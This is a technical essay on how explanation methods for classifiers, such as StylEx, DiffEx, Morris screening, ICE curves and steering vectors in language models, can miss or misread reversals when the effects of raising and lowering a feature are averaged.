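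An attribute can be easy to recognise and still combine more than one feature. Google Research's *Introducing StylEx* claims that changing one attribute does not affect the others, but the supplement lists "Lips Thickness & Position" as the fifth attribute for perceived age.

### The reproduction study

In *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues rebuilt StylEx in a different software framework. The original training code was not available, so they copied the weights of the only model that Lang and colleagues had released, which was for perceived age. Using 250 encoded face images, AttFind found the same top four attributes as in the original paper: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair.

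In a repeat of the user study with 30 people in each part, participants identified the correct animation 94% of the time for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original figures.

This shows that repeating the search with the same generator and classifier gives the same result, but not that a newly trained generator would lead to the same attributes. Van de Geijn and colleagues trained a generator on small images of the digits 8 and 9, but training was unstable and sometimes got stuck, and they ran out of time to run AttFind on it. They could not reproduce the findings for the other classifiers. They describe AttFind as shifting each attribute by a fixed amount, without mentioning the discard rule, and they did not test that rule.

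Penzel and Denzler imagined an age classifier with a reversal, one that associates grey hair with age but fully white hair with youth. The discard rule did not remove hair colour in either study, so the average response did not rise in both directions over the range that AttFind tested. Such a reversal could still exist in individual images or beyond that range.

### When the discard rule gives the wrong answer

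There are good reasons for a rule like this. StylEx is supposed to produce explanations such as "if the pupils were larger, the probability of 'cat' would fall", which need a single direction. The rule would also remove edits that damage the image, which might make a cat look less like a cat whichever way the coordinate moves. But it would remove attributes with a real valley in their response curve too, and the averages alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

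A more serious problem is that the rule checks averages, so it can discard a coordinate that shows no reversal in any image. Suppose a coordinate has these effects on the target logit in two images:

| | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Image 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

In each image, raising and lowering the coordinate have opposite effects. But averaged across the images, both changes raise the logit by 1, so AttFind discards the coordinate, even though moving it in one direction raises the logit by 3 in either image. A coordinate that adds only 0.5 to the logit in both images when raised, and subtracts 0.5 when lowered, would pass.

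This happens because the directional part is +2 in the first image and −2 in the second, so it averages to zero, while the common part is +1 in both and averages to +1. If the logit had been a straight line in each image, the common parts would have been zero, and the averages could not both have been positive. StylEx might still not have selected the coordinate, because effects of +2 and −2 in one image and −2 and +2 in the other average to zero in both directions.

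Two different classifiers could produce the four numbers in the table. In the first, the logit is $x^2$ for both images. The first image starts at $x = 1$, the second starts at $x = -1$, and the step is 1. Extreme values in either direction are then evidence for the target class, and the curve reverses at zero, between the two starting points. In the second classifier, the logit changes with the shift $a$ as $1.5 \times 3^{a}$ in the first image and $1.5 \times 3^{-a}$ in the second. Neither curve reverses, but the attribute has opposite meanings in the two images. Discarding the coordinate hides both patterns from the user.

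In the published pseudo-code, AttFind can also select a discarded coordinate later, although the footnote suggests otherwise, because it recalculates the averages after each selection. If AttFind first selects another attribute that explains the second image, it removes that image, and the averages for the discarded coordinate become +3 and −1, so it can then select that coordinate. Whether an influential attribute appears in the explanation can therefore depend on which others AttFind found earlier.

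The rule can also miss real reversals. Suppose raising a coordinate adds 1 to the logit in each of three images. Lowering it also adds 1 in the first two but subtracts 4 in the third. The average change is +1 for raising and −0.67 for lowering, so AttFind keeps the coordinate with the direction "raise", even though two of the three images respond the same way in both directions.

AttFind selects the coordinate that most increases the target logit, so it passes over one that lowers the logit in both directions, even without a discard rule. For example, it would choose a coordinate with average changes of +0.1 and −0.1 over one with −4 and −4. In a two-class model, moving the coordinate that lowers the logit both ways would make the classifier more confident in its original prediction. That could be important to someone who wants to know what supports a prediction, but StylEx looks for changes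 that would overturn it.

The cut-off at zero is another weakness. Averages of +2 and +0.01 lead to rejection, while +2 and −0.01 do not, although image generation could easily introduce an error larger than the 0.02 difference between the second averages. A small tolerance would avoid this.

StylEx can explain a single image in two ways. It can rank the attributes by their separate effects on that image, or it can change them one at a time, each time choosing the attribute with the largest effect given the earlier changes, until the classifier's decision changes. The second method can find attributes that matter only in combination. In one of the paper's examples, three changes to a leaf each have a small effect but together change the decision. Both methods use only the attributes that AttFind has already found, so a coordinate that AttFind discarded can't appear in either explanation,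 even if its effect on the image is large and has a clear direction.

For each coordinate, AttFind could count the images for which the classifier's confidence rises only when the coordinate is raised, rises only when it is lowered, rises both ways, or falls both ways. It already records the information needed for these counts, so it would not need to run the classifier again. In the two-image example, the first two groups would each contain one image and the third would be empty. A user could then see that the direction that raises confidence differs between the images and that neither shows a reversal.

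### DiffEx with named edits

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, replace StylEx's unnamed coordinates with edits named in advance. Their method, DiffEx, gives a few images to a model that handles both pictures and text, and prompts it to list relevant attributes in levels. The list for faces includes mouth features, then beards and moustaches, then particular styles such as the Balbo beard. A text-to-image model makes each edit. Unlike StylEx, DiffEx doesn't need a new generator for every classifier or a person to work out what each coordinate does. It can also edit whole scenes, for example by adding a tractor to make a picture look more rural.

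DiffEx measures an attribute's influence as

$$I(s) = \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i, s), y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(x_i, y) \right|$$

where $g(x_i, s)$ is image $x_i$ after edit $s$, and $C$ is the logit of class $y$. It starts with broad groups of attributes, keeps the few with the greatest influence above a threshold, and tries more specific versions of those. A specific version stays in the search only if its influence is greater than that of the group it came from.

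The absolute value lets DiffEx find edits that lower a score, such as adding glasses, which consistently reduces an age classifier's score for "young". But DiffEx tests each edit in only one direction when ranking, and opposite effects in different images can still cancel. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), avoided this cancellation by defining influence as the average of the absolute changes in individual images. However, its search ranked candidates by the average score after editing.

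The next table shows all three measures for invented attributes. A cell with two numbers gives the change in each of two images, and the last two columns use only the "raised" edit.

| Raised | Lowered | AttFind | Absolute value of the average | Average of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | −2, −2 | +2, direction "raise" | 2 | 2 |
| +2, +2 | +2, +2 | Discarded | 2 | 2 |
| +3, −1 | −1, +3 | Discarded | 1 | 2 |
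| +2, −2 | −2, +2 | 0 in both directions | 0 | 2 |
| −4, −4 | −4, −4 | Passed over | 4 | 4 |

Kazimi and colleagues' measure ranks the last attribute first, although AttFind would never select it while another coordinate had a positive average. The measure also keeps the attributes in the second and third rows. But it gives the first two rows the same score, although lowering the attribute has opposite effects in those two rows. A user could not tell from the ranking alone which of these attributes has a consistent direction.

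Some attributes need only a one-way test. A cat without a collar can only be given one, and DiffEx found that adding a collar makes a classifier more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more of the dogs in its training images wore one. Other attributes can change in either direction. DiffEx's list for birds includes short, medium and long tails, and small, medium and big eyes. Shortening and then lengthening the same bird's tail would test both directions, but DiffEx ranks such edits separately and doesn't pair them. Both "closed mouth" and "open mouth" are among its top five attributes for the cat and dog classifier, but their influence scores have no sign, so the ranking doesn't show whether opening and closing the mouth push the classifier in opposite directions or the same one.

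Searching from broad groups to specific attributes can also miss an effect. If adding a generic beard barely changes the average score, DiffEx may never test a Balbo beard, even if that style has a strong effect.

Kazimi and colleagues asked participants to identify the attribute shown in each method's output for a bird classifier. Participants were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. Like the StylEx study, this one measured how easily people recognise an attribute, which provides little evidence about whether a ranking describes the attribute's effect correctly.

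### DiffEx for microscopy

Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) developed a separate method, also called *DiffEx*, to find subtle differences between cells. It is closer to StylEx, and trains an encoder and a diffusion model with the same kind of classifier penalty. It then learns a set of directions in the encoder's output that produce distinct visual changes. The numbers that make up "direction 5", for example, can differ from image to image, although training encourages the direction to have a similar visible effect on each.

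This version does test both ways. Its pseudo-code shifts every direction by plus and minus a chosen strength, records the average change in the target class's probability, and looks for the largest increase. Like AttFind, it then removes the images that the selected direction explains. But it apparently has no equivalent of the discard rule. If raising and lowering a direction increased the probability by 0.3 and 0.2, the method would report a positive effect of 0.3, and the user would not learn that lowering the direction also increases the probability.

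In one example with ten directions, direction 5 with a positive sign was the most important for a gender classifier, and it shortened women's hair. Direction 6 with a negative sign added makeup to men and raised the probability of "female". Each sign shows whether the positive or negative shift had the larger effect, but not what the other shift did.

In the cell experiments, Bourou and colleagues edited images of untreated cells and of cells treated with nocodazole, a drug that scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus. When they edited untreated cells to look treated to the classifier, the Golgi apparatus became more scattered, and when they edited treated cells to look untreated, it became more compact. This matches the drug's known effect and suggests that the classifier associates scattering with treatment in both groups. But the two edits start from different cells, so they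 don't show how the classifier would respond if the Golgi apparatus in one cell became more compact and then more scattered.

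## Averages over many inputs and full response curves

AttFind averages an attribute's effects across images, so it can discard an attribute whose effects point in opposite directions in different images and cancel out. Engineers who test large simulation models ran into the same problem earlier. Their models can have hundreds of inputs and take a lot of computation to run, so they look for tests that need few runs to separate the few important inputs from the rest.

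### Elementary effects

In 1991 Morris proposed such a test in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The method changes one feature at a time from many random starting points, and it doesn't assume that the output is monotonic. Each change gives an elementary effect, which for feature $i$ is

$$d_i(x) = \frac{y(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_k) - y(x)}{\Delta}$$

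where $y$ is the output, $k$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the step size. After changing one feature, the method moves on from the new point and changes another, in random order, until every feature has moved once. Such a trajectory takes $k + 1$ runs and gives one elementary effect per feature. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, give 10 to 50 trajectories as typical. With 20 features, ten trajectories take 210 runs, while two-sided queries at ten inputs would take 410.

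Morris summarised each feature by the mean of its elementary effects, $\mu$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. The mean can be misleading if the curve changes direction. In the toy model, the logits at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$ are −2, 1, 2, 1 and −2, so the successive changes are +3, +1, −1 and −3. Their mean is 0, even though $x$ is the model's only feature.

Campolongo and colleagues therefore added the mean of the absolute effects over $r$ trajectories:

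$$\mu_i^* = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \left| d_i(x^{(j)}) \right|$$

For the toy model, the mean absolute effect is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2. It needs no extra runs, but it loses the direction of the effect, so they recommend looking at $\mu$ as well. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) uses the mean absolute effect because positive and negative effects can cancel out in the plain mean.

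Taking absolute values doesn't remove the dependence on step size. With a step of 2, the toy model's elementary effects are +2, 0 and −2, and the mean absolute effect drops to 1.33. With a step of 4, the only possible move is from 1 to 5. The logit is the same at both points, so the mean effect and the mean absolute effect are both zero.

### Why a large spread is ambiguous

The standard deviation shows that a feature's effect varies, but not why. The sets of effects in this table all have the same mean absolute value.

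| Elementary effects | Mean | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation | What could produce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A straight line with the same slope for every input |
| 0, +1, +2, +5 | 2 | 2 | 1.87 | A rising curve that gets steeper, or rising lines whose slopes differ between inputs |
| +3, +1, −1, −3 | 0 | 2 | 2.24 | A curve that reverses, or lines that rise for some inputs and fall for others |

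The toy model produces the last row with a reversal, but a model with the logit $z = wx$ can produce the same row without one. If the second feature $w$ is 3, 1, −1 and −3 in four inputs, raising $x$ by 1 changes their logits by those same amounts. Each input has a straight response curve, so raising and lowering $x$ always have opposite effects. The effect of $x$ depends on $w$, which statisticians call an interaction.

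All three summaries are the same for both models. According to *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019), Morris pointed out that his method can't separate nonlinear effects from interactions. Some later guides give only one of these explanations. Campolongo and colleagues attribute a low mean with a high mean absolute effect to the values of the other features, which is wrong for the toy model because it has no other features. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) attributes the same combination to a nonlinear effect, which is wrong for $z = wx$, where the logit is linear in $x$ for every input.

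The ambiguity arises because each trajectory moves a feature only once, so two elementary effects of the same feature almost always come from inputs that also differ in other features. To find a reversal, an experimenter has to hold the other features fixed and move the feature through at least two successive steps. A two-sided query does this with three runs, at $x - s$, $x$ and $x + s$.

### Individual curves and their average

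Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, avoid the ambiguity by plotting a separate curve for each input. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each is a response curve for one row of the data, traced over every value of the feature that occurs in the data. The partial dependence curve is their average:

$$\bar{f}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v, c_i)$$

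where $v$ is the value of the chosen feature and $c_i$ stands for the other features of input $i$.

In one simulation, they generated 1,000 cases from the formula

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

with all three features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The bracket equals 1 when $X_3$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so the slope for $X_2$ is +5 in about half the cases and −5 in the rest. They then fitted a model made of many decision trees. Its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was almost flat, which would suggest that $X_2$ hardly matters. The individual curves were roughly straight lines, some rising and some falling. Raising and lowering $X_2$ would have opposite effects on nearly every input, but the direction would differ between inputs.

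In a second simulation, $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 + \text{noise}$, each individual curve for $X_1$ is a parabola with its lowest point near zero, and changing $X_2$ only shifts it up or down. When $X_1$ is near zero, raising it and lowering it both increase the output. The average curve is also a parabola, so in this case it correctly shows the reversal found in every individual curve.

The average is sometimes less reliable. These invented examples give the probabilities for two inputs at a low, middle and high value of a feature.

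| What happens | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs respond in opposite directions | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| One curve has a peak and the other a valley | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Both curves have a peak | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.65, 0.25 |
| Neither curve reverses | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 |

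The average can be flat when the individual curves contain two reversals or none. In the last row, the average has a peak that neither input has, because one curve rises early and the other falls late.

Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve, which makes it easier to distinguish a reversal within one input from a difference between inputs. If an input's slope changes sign, that input has a reversal. If some inputs have positive slopes throughout and others have negative slopes throughout, the direction of the effect differs between inputs but doesn't reverse for any of them.

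A model fitted to data from a clinical trial of 156 patients with depression predicted opposite treatment effects for different patients. It predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the prediction, but switching an individual patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a span equal to almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones. Because treatment has only two values, a patient's curve can't change direction, so the flat average comes entirely from differences between patients.

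A flexible model can also learn such differences from noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues created 19 artificial datasets in which treatment had the same effect on everyone, fitted the same kind of model to each, and mixed the real plot with the 19 others. The real plot stood out clearly. A random guess would have only a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, so this is reasonable evidence that the interaction is real.

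In Goldstein and colleagues' data on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines, some individual curves reverse. A neural network's predicted taste score rose with pH on average, but for many low-alcohol wines it fell first and then rose. No low-alcohol wines in the data had a pH in the range where their curves rose, and Goldstein and colleagues think the network probably carried the upward trend over from stronger wines. They could see this gap in the data because they put a dot on each curve at the wine's actual pH, which is an easy way to check whether a reversal lies near any real data.

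### Gradual edits to photographs

Tracing a curve for a photograph takes a whole series of edited images. Penzel and Denzler produce the series with an image generator that removes noise in steps while following a written instruction. At each step, the generator estimates the noise once without the instruction, $e_0$, and once with it, $e_c$. It then combines the two:

$$\bar{e} = e_0 + s\,(e_c - e_0)$$

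The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the result is $e_c$, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the instruction. A second scale controls how closely the image resembles the original. To darken a dog's coat, they used the instruction "change the fur color to black" and raised $s$ from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15.

Equal steps in guidance don't produce equal changes in colour. In Penzel and Denzler's pictures, one animal's coat darkened at a much lower guidance scale than another's. This unevenness stretches or squeezes the response curve, but it can't create a reversal as long as the coat keeps getting darker.

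Each series of edits also goes in only one direction. A series that darkens a light-furred dog may pass through several reversals, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same dog's coat became lighter, which would need a second instruction. Penzel and Denzler used "change the fur color to bright white" only on animals that started with dark fur.

They summarise each curve with the expected property gradient magnitude, which is the average absolute slope over the $n$ edited images:

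$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|\nabla F(I_j)\right|$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's output and $I_j$ is the $j$th image. A score of 0.01 means the output changes on average by one percentage point per step.

The average absolute step is 0.3 whether the output goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 or from 0.2 to 0.5 and back to 0.2. The average signed step is 0.3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Comparing the two averages for a single curve therefore shows whether the output changes direction from one tested point to the next, since they have the same size only if it never does. Campolongo and colleagues' two means are ambiguous when they combine steps from different inputs, but not when all the steps come from one input.

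Penzel and Denzler normally estimate slopes with central differences, which compare the images on either side of a point. In the sequence 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, the central difference at the peak is zero, so their score would be slightly lower. In a series of dozens of images, one such point has little effect on the score. But if the output alternated between two values from image to image, every central difference away from the ends would be zero. For their zigzag example, they switch to differences between neighbouring images.

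### The permutation test

An imperfect generator adds random variation to the images, and this alone can produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore test whether the order of the outputs matters. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time, and call the original score significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme.

Suppose the outputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average absolute step between consecutive outputs is 0.2. Shuffling the outputs into 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 raises the average to 0.47. Compared with other orderings of the same values, a smooth curve therefore has an unusually low average step, and a zigzag has an unusually high one.

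The test can detect a parabola, which an ordinary correlation coefficient would miss if the two sides were symmetrical. But it also detects a steady rise, so a significant result shows only that the output depends on the strength of the edit in some orderly way, not whether the effect is large enough to matter.

### Cats and dogs

The fur-colour experiment used a network trained on ordinary photographs and two biased networks, one trained only on dark cats and light dogs and the other only on light cats and dark dogs. Penzel and Denzler sorted the photographs by asking a model that handles images and text whether each animal had dark fur, then checked the results by hand. The biased networks were right about 93% of the time on test photographs with the same bias as their training photographs, but less than half the time on photographs with the opposite bias.

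These are the published scores for darkening the fur and, separately, the background.

| Training photographs | Fur colour | Prediction changes | Background | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six scores are significant, even the background score of 0.00006. They come from a single photograph of a light-furred dog, so the small differences between the fur scores are weak evidence about the networks in general.

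The two biased networks have almost the same fur scores, 0.0109 and 0.0110, which do not show that the networks respond in opposite directions. Penzel and Denzler report that both networks followed the fur colour and ignored the animal. As the coat darkened, the network trained on dark cats must therefore have switched from "dog" to "cat", and the one trained on dark dogs from "cat" to "dog".

The score also can't show whether a prediction will change, because that depends on where the output starts. A rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't change the prediction, but a much smaller rise from 0.48 to 0.52 does.

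The ordinary network's score is surprisingly high, given that the network predicted "dog" throughout. The edits cover 91 steps, so a score of 0.0099 implies a total change of about 0.9. If the output was a probability, it could rise by at most 0.5 without changing the prediction, so the curve must also have gone down somewhere. Small fluctuations between generated images could explain this. However, the paper mentions using a subset of the edits, and with fewer steps a steady rise might explain the score. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

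Larger samples separate the networks more clearly:

| Photographs | Ordinary | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light-furred dog | 0.0099 | 0.0109 | 0.0110 |
| Ten light-furred dogs with checked edits | 0.0060 | 0.0086 | 0.0089 |
| Ten dark-furred cats with checked edits | 0.0064 | 0.0121 | 0.0108 |
| All light-furred test dogs | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| All dark-furred test cats | 0.0015 | 0.0047 | 0.0031 |

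Over the full test sets, the biased networks score about two to four times as high as the ordinary one. This is much better evidence than the single dog that they rely on fur colour. For the samples of ten, Penzel and Denzler averaged the curves before calculating the score, so opposite movements in different photographs could cancel out before the absolute value was taken.

They also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a network's prediction. For the biased networks, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, against at most 68% for methods that mark important regions of an image. The comparison slightly favors the score, because it uses the outputs for the edited images. Those outputs already show whether the prediction changed, so anyone who has traced the curve can read the answer from it directly.

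The background edits worked less well because the generator sometimes changed the animal instead of the background, and in one case replaced the animal. For the larger background test, Penzel and Denzler instead used a fixed mask to brighten or darken the edges of each photograph. Even then, the ordinary network classified some dogs as cats at the strongest settings, perhaps because the mask also affected the animals.

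### Skin lesions, hair and rotating toys

Some features can only be raised. In a public archive of skin photographs, many harmless moles appear next to brightly coloured patches that doctors stuck on children's skin in one study. Penzel and Denzler trained four types of network to tell moles from melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, with patches in half of the mole photographs. They then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma photographs, using five different patches for each.

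The networks trained with patches had average scores of 0.0021 to 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 or less for networks trained without them. In three of the four types, the average prediction changed from melanoma to harmless mole. A patch can't be reduced in a photograph that doesn't have one, so only increases can be tested. Comparing no patch with a full patch would be enough to expose the error, but the curve also shows how visible the patch has to be to cause it.

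Penzel and Denzler had imagined a reversal for hair colour. They gradually turned a young person's hair grey-white and tested eight types of network after every round of training. The score for "young" often fell quickly once the hair reached a certain shade, but they don't report that it recovered. They stopped at a guidance scale of 9.75 because stronger edits added other visible changes. The same edit on a second young person had almost no effect on most networks, so a curve for one photograph doesn't show how networks will respond to others.

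The clearest reversals in their work come from real photographs. They photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus through a full rotation on a turntable. They then used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare the photographs with ten descriptions of each animal. The stegosaurus matched its own descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back, so turning it either way from its side view made the match worse. CLIP still identified all three toys correctly at every angle.

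If a rotation changes the output at all, the output must reverse direction at some point, because a full turn brings it back to where it started. The average absolute slope was nearly the same for the stegosaurus (0.00140) and the elephant (0.00141), but the elephant matched its descriptions best at a different angle, just past half a turn, so choosing a good camera position requires the full curve.

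### When two tests are enough

Testing one increase and one decrease in a feature is enough when the question is only about those two changes. If an applicant wants to know whether one more or one fewer year of work experience would alter a decision, running the model on both versions answers the question without the full response curve. Two tests can also refute a claim that the output is monotonic, provided both move the output in the same direction by more than the noise. If a feature has only three possible values and the input has the middle one, the two tests cover both alternatives while the other features stay fixed.

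A claim about a whole range of feature values requires a full response curve, because opposite effects from raising and lowering the feature don't rule out a peak between the tested values or just beyond them. A curve is also needed to locate a peak or valley, to interpret results that change with the step size, and to test features that repeat, such as rotation or the day of the week. The points on the curve should be closer together than the narrowest reversal that would matter, and they should stay within the range of real data.

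For 100 inputs with 20 features each, two-sided queries take 4,100 runs, while curves with 11 points take 20,100. It is therefore sensible to run the two-sided queries first and count the patterns of signs before averaging. Curves are then most useful for inputs where raising and lowering the feature both move confidence in the same direction. If the two changes have opposite effects, but raising the feature increases confidence for some inputs and decreases it for others, it helps to trace a few inputs from each group, since the cause could be an interaction or a peak that lies between the two groups. It is also worth tracing a random sample of the cases that look monotonic, to estimate how often the two-sided queries missed a reversal.

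## Raising and lowering internal features of language models

Researchers can raise or lower a feature inside a language model by changing one number, the multiple of the feature's direction that steering adds to the model's activations. Because this number can be positive or negative, they can easily test both raising and lowering over a wide range, without editing images or writing a second instruction.

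### Next-word prediction as classification

A language model's classes are the tokens (words or word pieces) in its vocabulary. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) scores next-token predictions like those of any other classifier. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the correct class is "Thursday", and Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested, chooses it from about 256,000 tokens.

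Steering replaces the activations $h$ at some layer with

$$h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Researchers often compute $v$ as a difference of means: the average activation over texts that express a concept, such as joy, minus the average over texts that don't. A two-sided query on the feature runs the model at strengths $0$, $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$.

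If neither raising nor lowering a feature changes the output, the experimenter may have steered at the wrong layer. Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" to prompts whose answer was London. Steering worked at layer 22 of 26 but had no effect at layer 13, the usual choice. Yet a separately trained classifier could read the concept from the activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those well before steering worked. According to Billa, a steering direction works when the model's output layer, applied to that direction, gives a high score to the target token.

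### A simplified model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues wanted to know how each token's probability depends on the steering strength. Real language models are too complicated for an exact answer, so they analysed a simplified one with four assumptions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every prompt contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token's probability depends only on whether it shares the prompt's concept, and is higher if it does.
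- The logits are a linear function of the activations that steering changes, with no further layers in between.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

They acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic, because real prompts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

For each token $z$, they define a quantity called the log-odds. It is the average log-probability of the token after the $q$ prompts that express the target concept, $P$, minus the average after $q$ prompts that don't, $N$:

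$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P} \ln p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N} \ln p(z \mid c_i)$$

In the simplified model, a token has positive log-odds if it belongs to the target concept and zero or negative log-odds if it doesn't. Steering then changes a token's probability from $p(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

This is a softmax over straight-line logits, and the slope of each logit is the token's log-odds.

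For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of only six words. "Ecstatic" and "happy" belong to joy, "grim" and "sad" to gloom, and "rain" and "sun" to weather. The steering vector is the difference between joyful and gloomy prompts, and the model is given a gloomy prompt. The table leaves out "sun", which always has two-thirds the probability of "rain".

| Strength | ecstatic | happy | rain | grim | sad | Both joy words |
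|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.280 | 0.605 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.341 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.948 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

A strength of 1 gives exactly the probabilities that the model would assign after a joyful prompt. Each word's log-odds is the logarithm of its probability in the row for strength 1 divided by its probability in the row for strength 0. The log-odds are 3.00 for "ecstatic", 2.01 for "happy", 0 for "rain", −0.92 for "grim" and −1.10 for "sad".

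### One peak for most tokens

Because these logits are straight lines, the earlier result about classes with in-between slopes also applies to tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that each token's probability has a single peak, except for tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, whose probabilities only rise or only fall. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens with no ties, only two tokens would be exceptions.

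A token's probability peaks at the strength where the average log-odds, which rises with strength, equals the token's own log-odds. Tokens with lower log-odds therefore peak at lower strengths, and every token outside the target concept peaks at a lower strength than any token inside it. In the example, "grim" peaks at a strength of about −1, "rain" at 0.56 and "happy" at 1.53. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think there may therefore be a useful range of strengths, in which target tokens are already likely but the model hasn't yet put nearly all its probability on one or two of them.

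They also prove, for one version of the training data, that the target tokens' peaks lie at positive strengths if the prompt comes from another concept and tokens rarely follow such prompts. A small enough increase in strength then raises the probability of every target token, and a small decrease lowers it. Larger steps can give a different result:

| Word | Prompt | Step size | Feature raised | Feature lowered |
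|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | Gloomy | 2 | +0.301 | −0.040 |
| happy | Gloomy | 5 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| happy | Joyful | 2 | −0.126 | −0.298 |
| rain | Gloomy | 0.5 | +0.032 | −0.046 |
| rain | Gloomy | 2 | −0.127 | −0.124 |

With a gloomy prompt, a step of 2 makes the joy direction appear to promote "happy", while a step of 5 makes the word appear to lose probability whether the feature is raised or lowered. The result also depends on the prompt. A joyful prompt starts where the gloomy one ends up at a strength of 1, so the peak for "happy" is only about half a unit away, and a step of 2 goes past it.

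Raising and lowering a feature can have opposite effects on confidence at one step size but not at another. In one example, the model initially predicts "sad" with a probability of 0.450. Raising the feature by 1 reduces confidence to 0.300, and lowering it by 1 increases confidence to 0.605. With a step of 2, both changes increase confidence. Raising the feature gives "ecstatic" a probability of 0.607, and lowering it gives "sad" a probability of 0.691.

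### The concept as a whole

Between strengths of 2 and 5, the probability of "happy" falls from 0.341 to 0.029, but the model isn't becoming less joyful. The probability has moved to "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept, $F$, always rises with the strength, because

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = F(1-F)\left(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}\right)$$

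where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the average log-odds of tokens inside and outside the concept. The first is always positive and the second never is. If $\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}$ were constant, the curve would be an exact sigmoid. In practice the difference changes with the strength, which stretches some parts of the curve and squeezes others.

The trend in a single word's probability can reverse because a stronger word from the same concept overtakes it. An experimenter who wants to know whether a direction promotes joy should add up the probabilities of many joyful words.

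Steps in either direction can still make other concepts less likely. For example, a step of 2 either way lowers the total probability of the two weather words from 0.250 to about 0.04. In general, if a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, its total probability approaches zero as the steps get larger in either direction.

### A loss that grows both ways

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also study the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ for the token that actually comes next. For small strengths, steering increases it by approximately

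$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often prompt $j$ occurs and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the log-odds under the model's probabilities for that prompt. For the gloomy prompt in the example, the variance is 0.63. A strength of either +0.1 or −0.1 therefore raises its average loss by about 0.003, and doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase.

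The loss is lowest at zero because the model has learned the training probabilities exactly, so any change to them makes its predictions worse on average. An increase in loss on both sides of zero is little evidence about the feature, because almost any direction that affects the probabilities would produce it.

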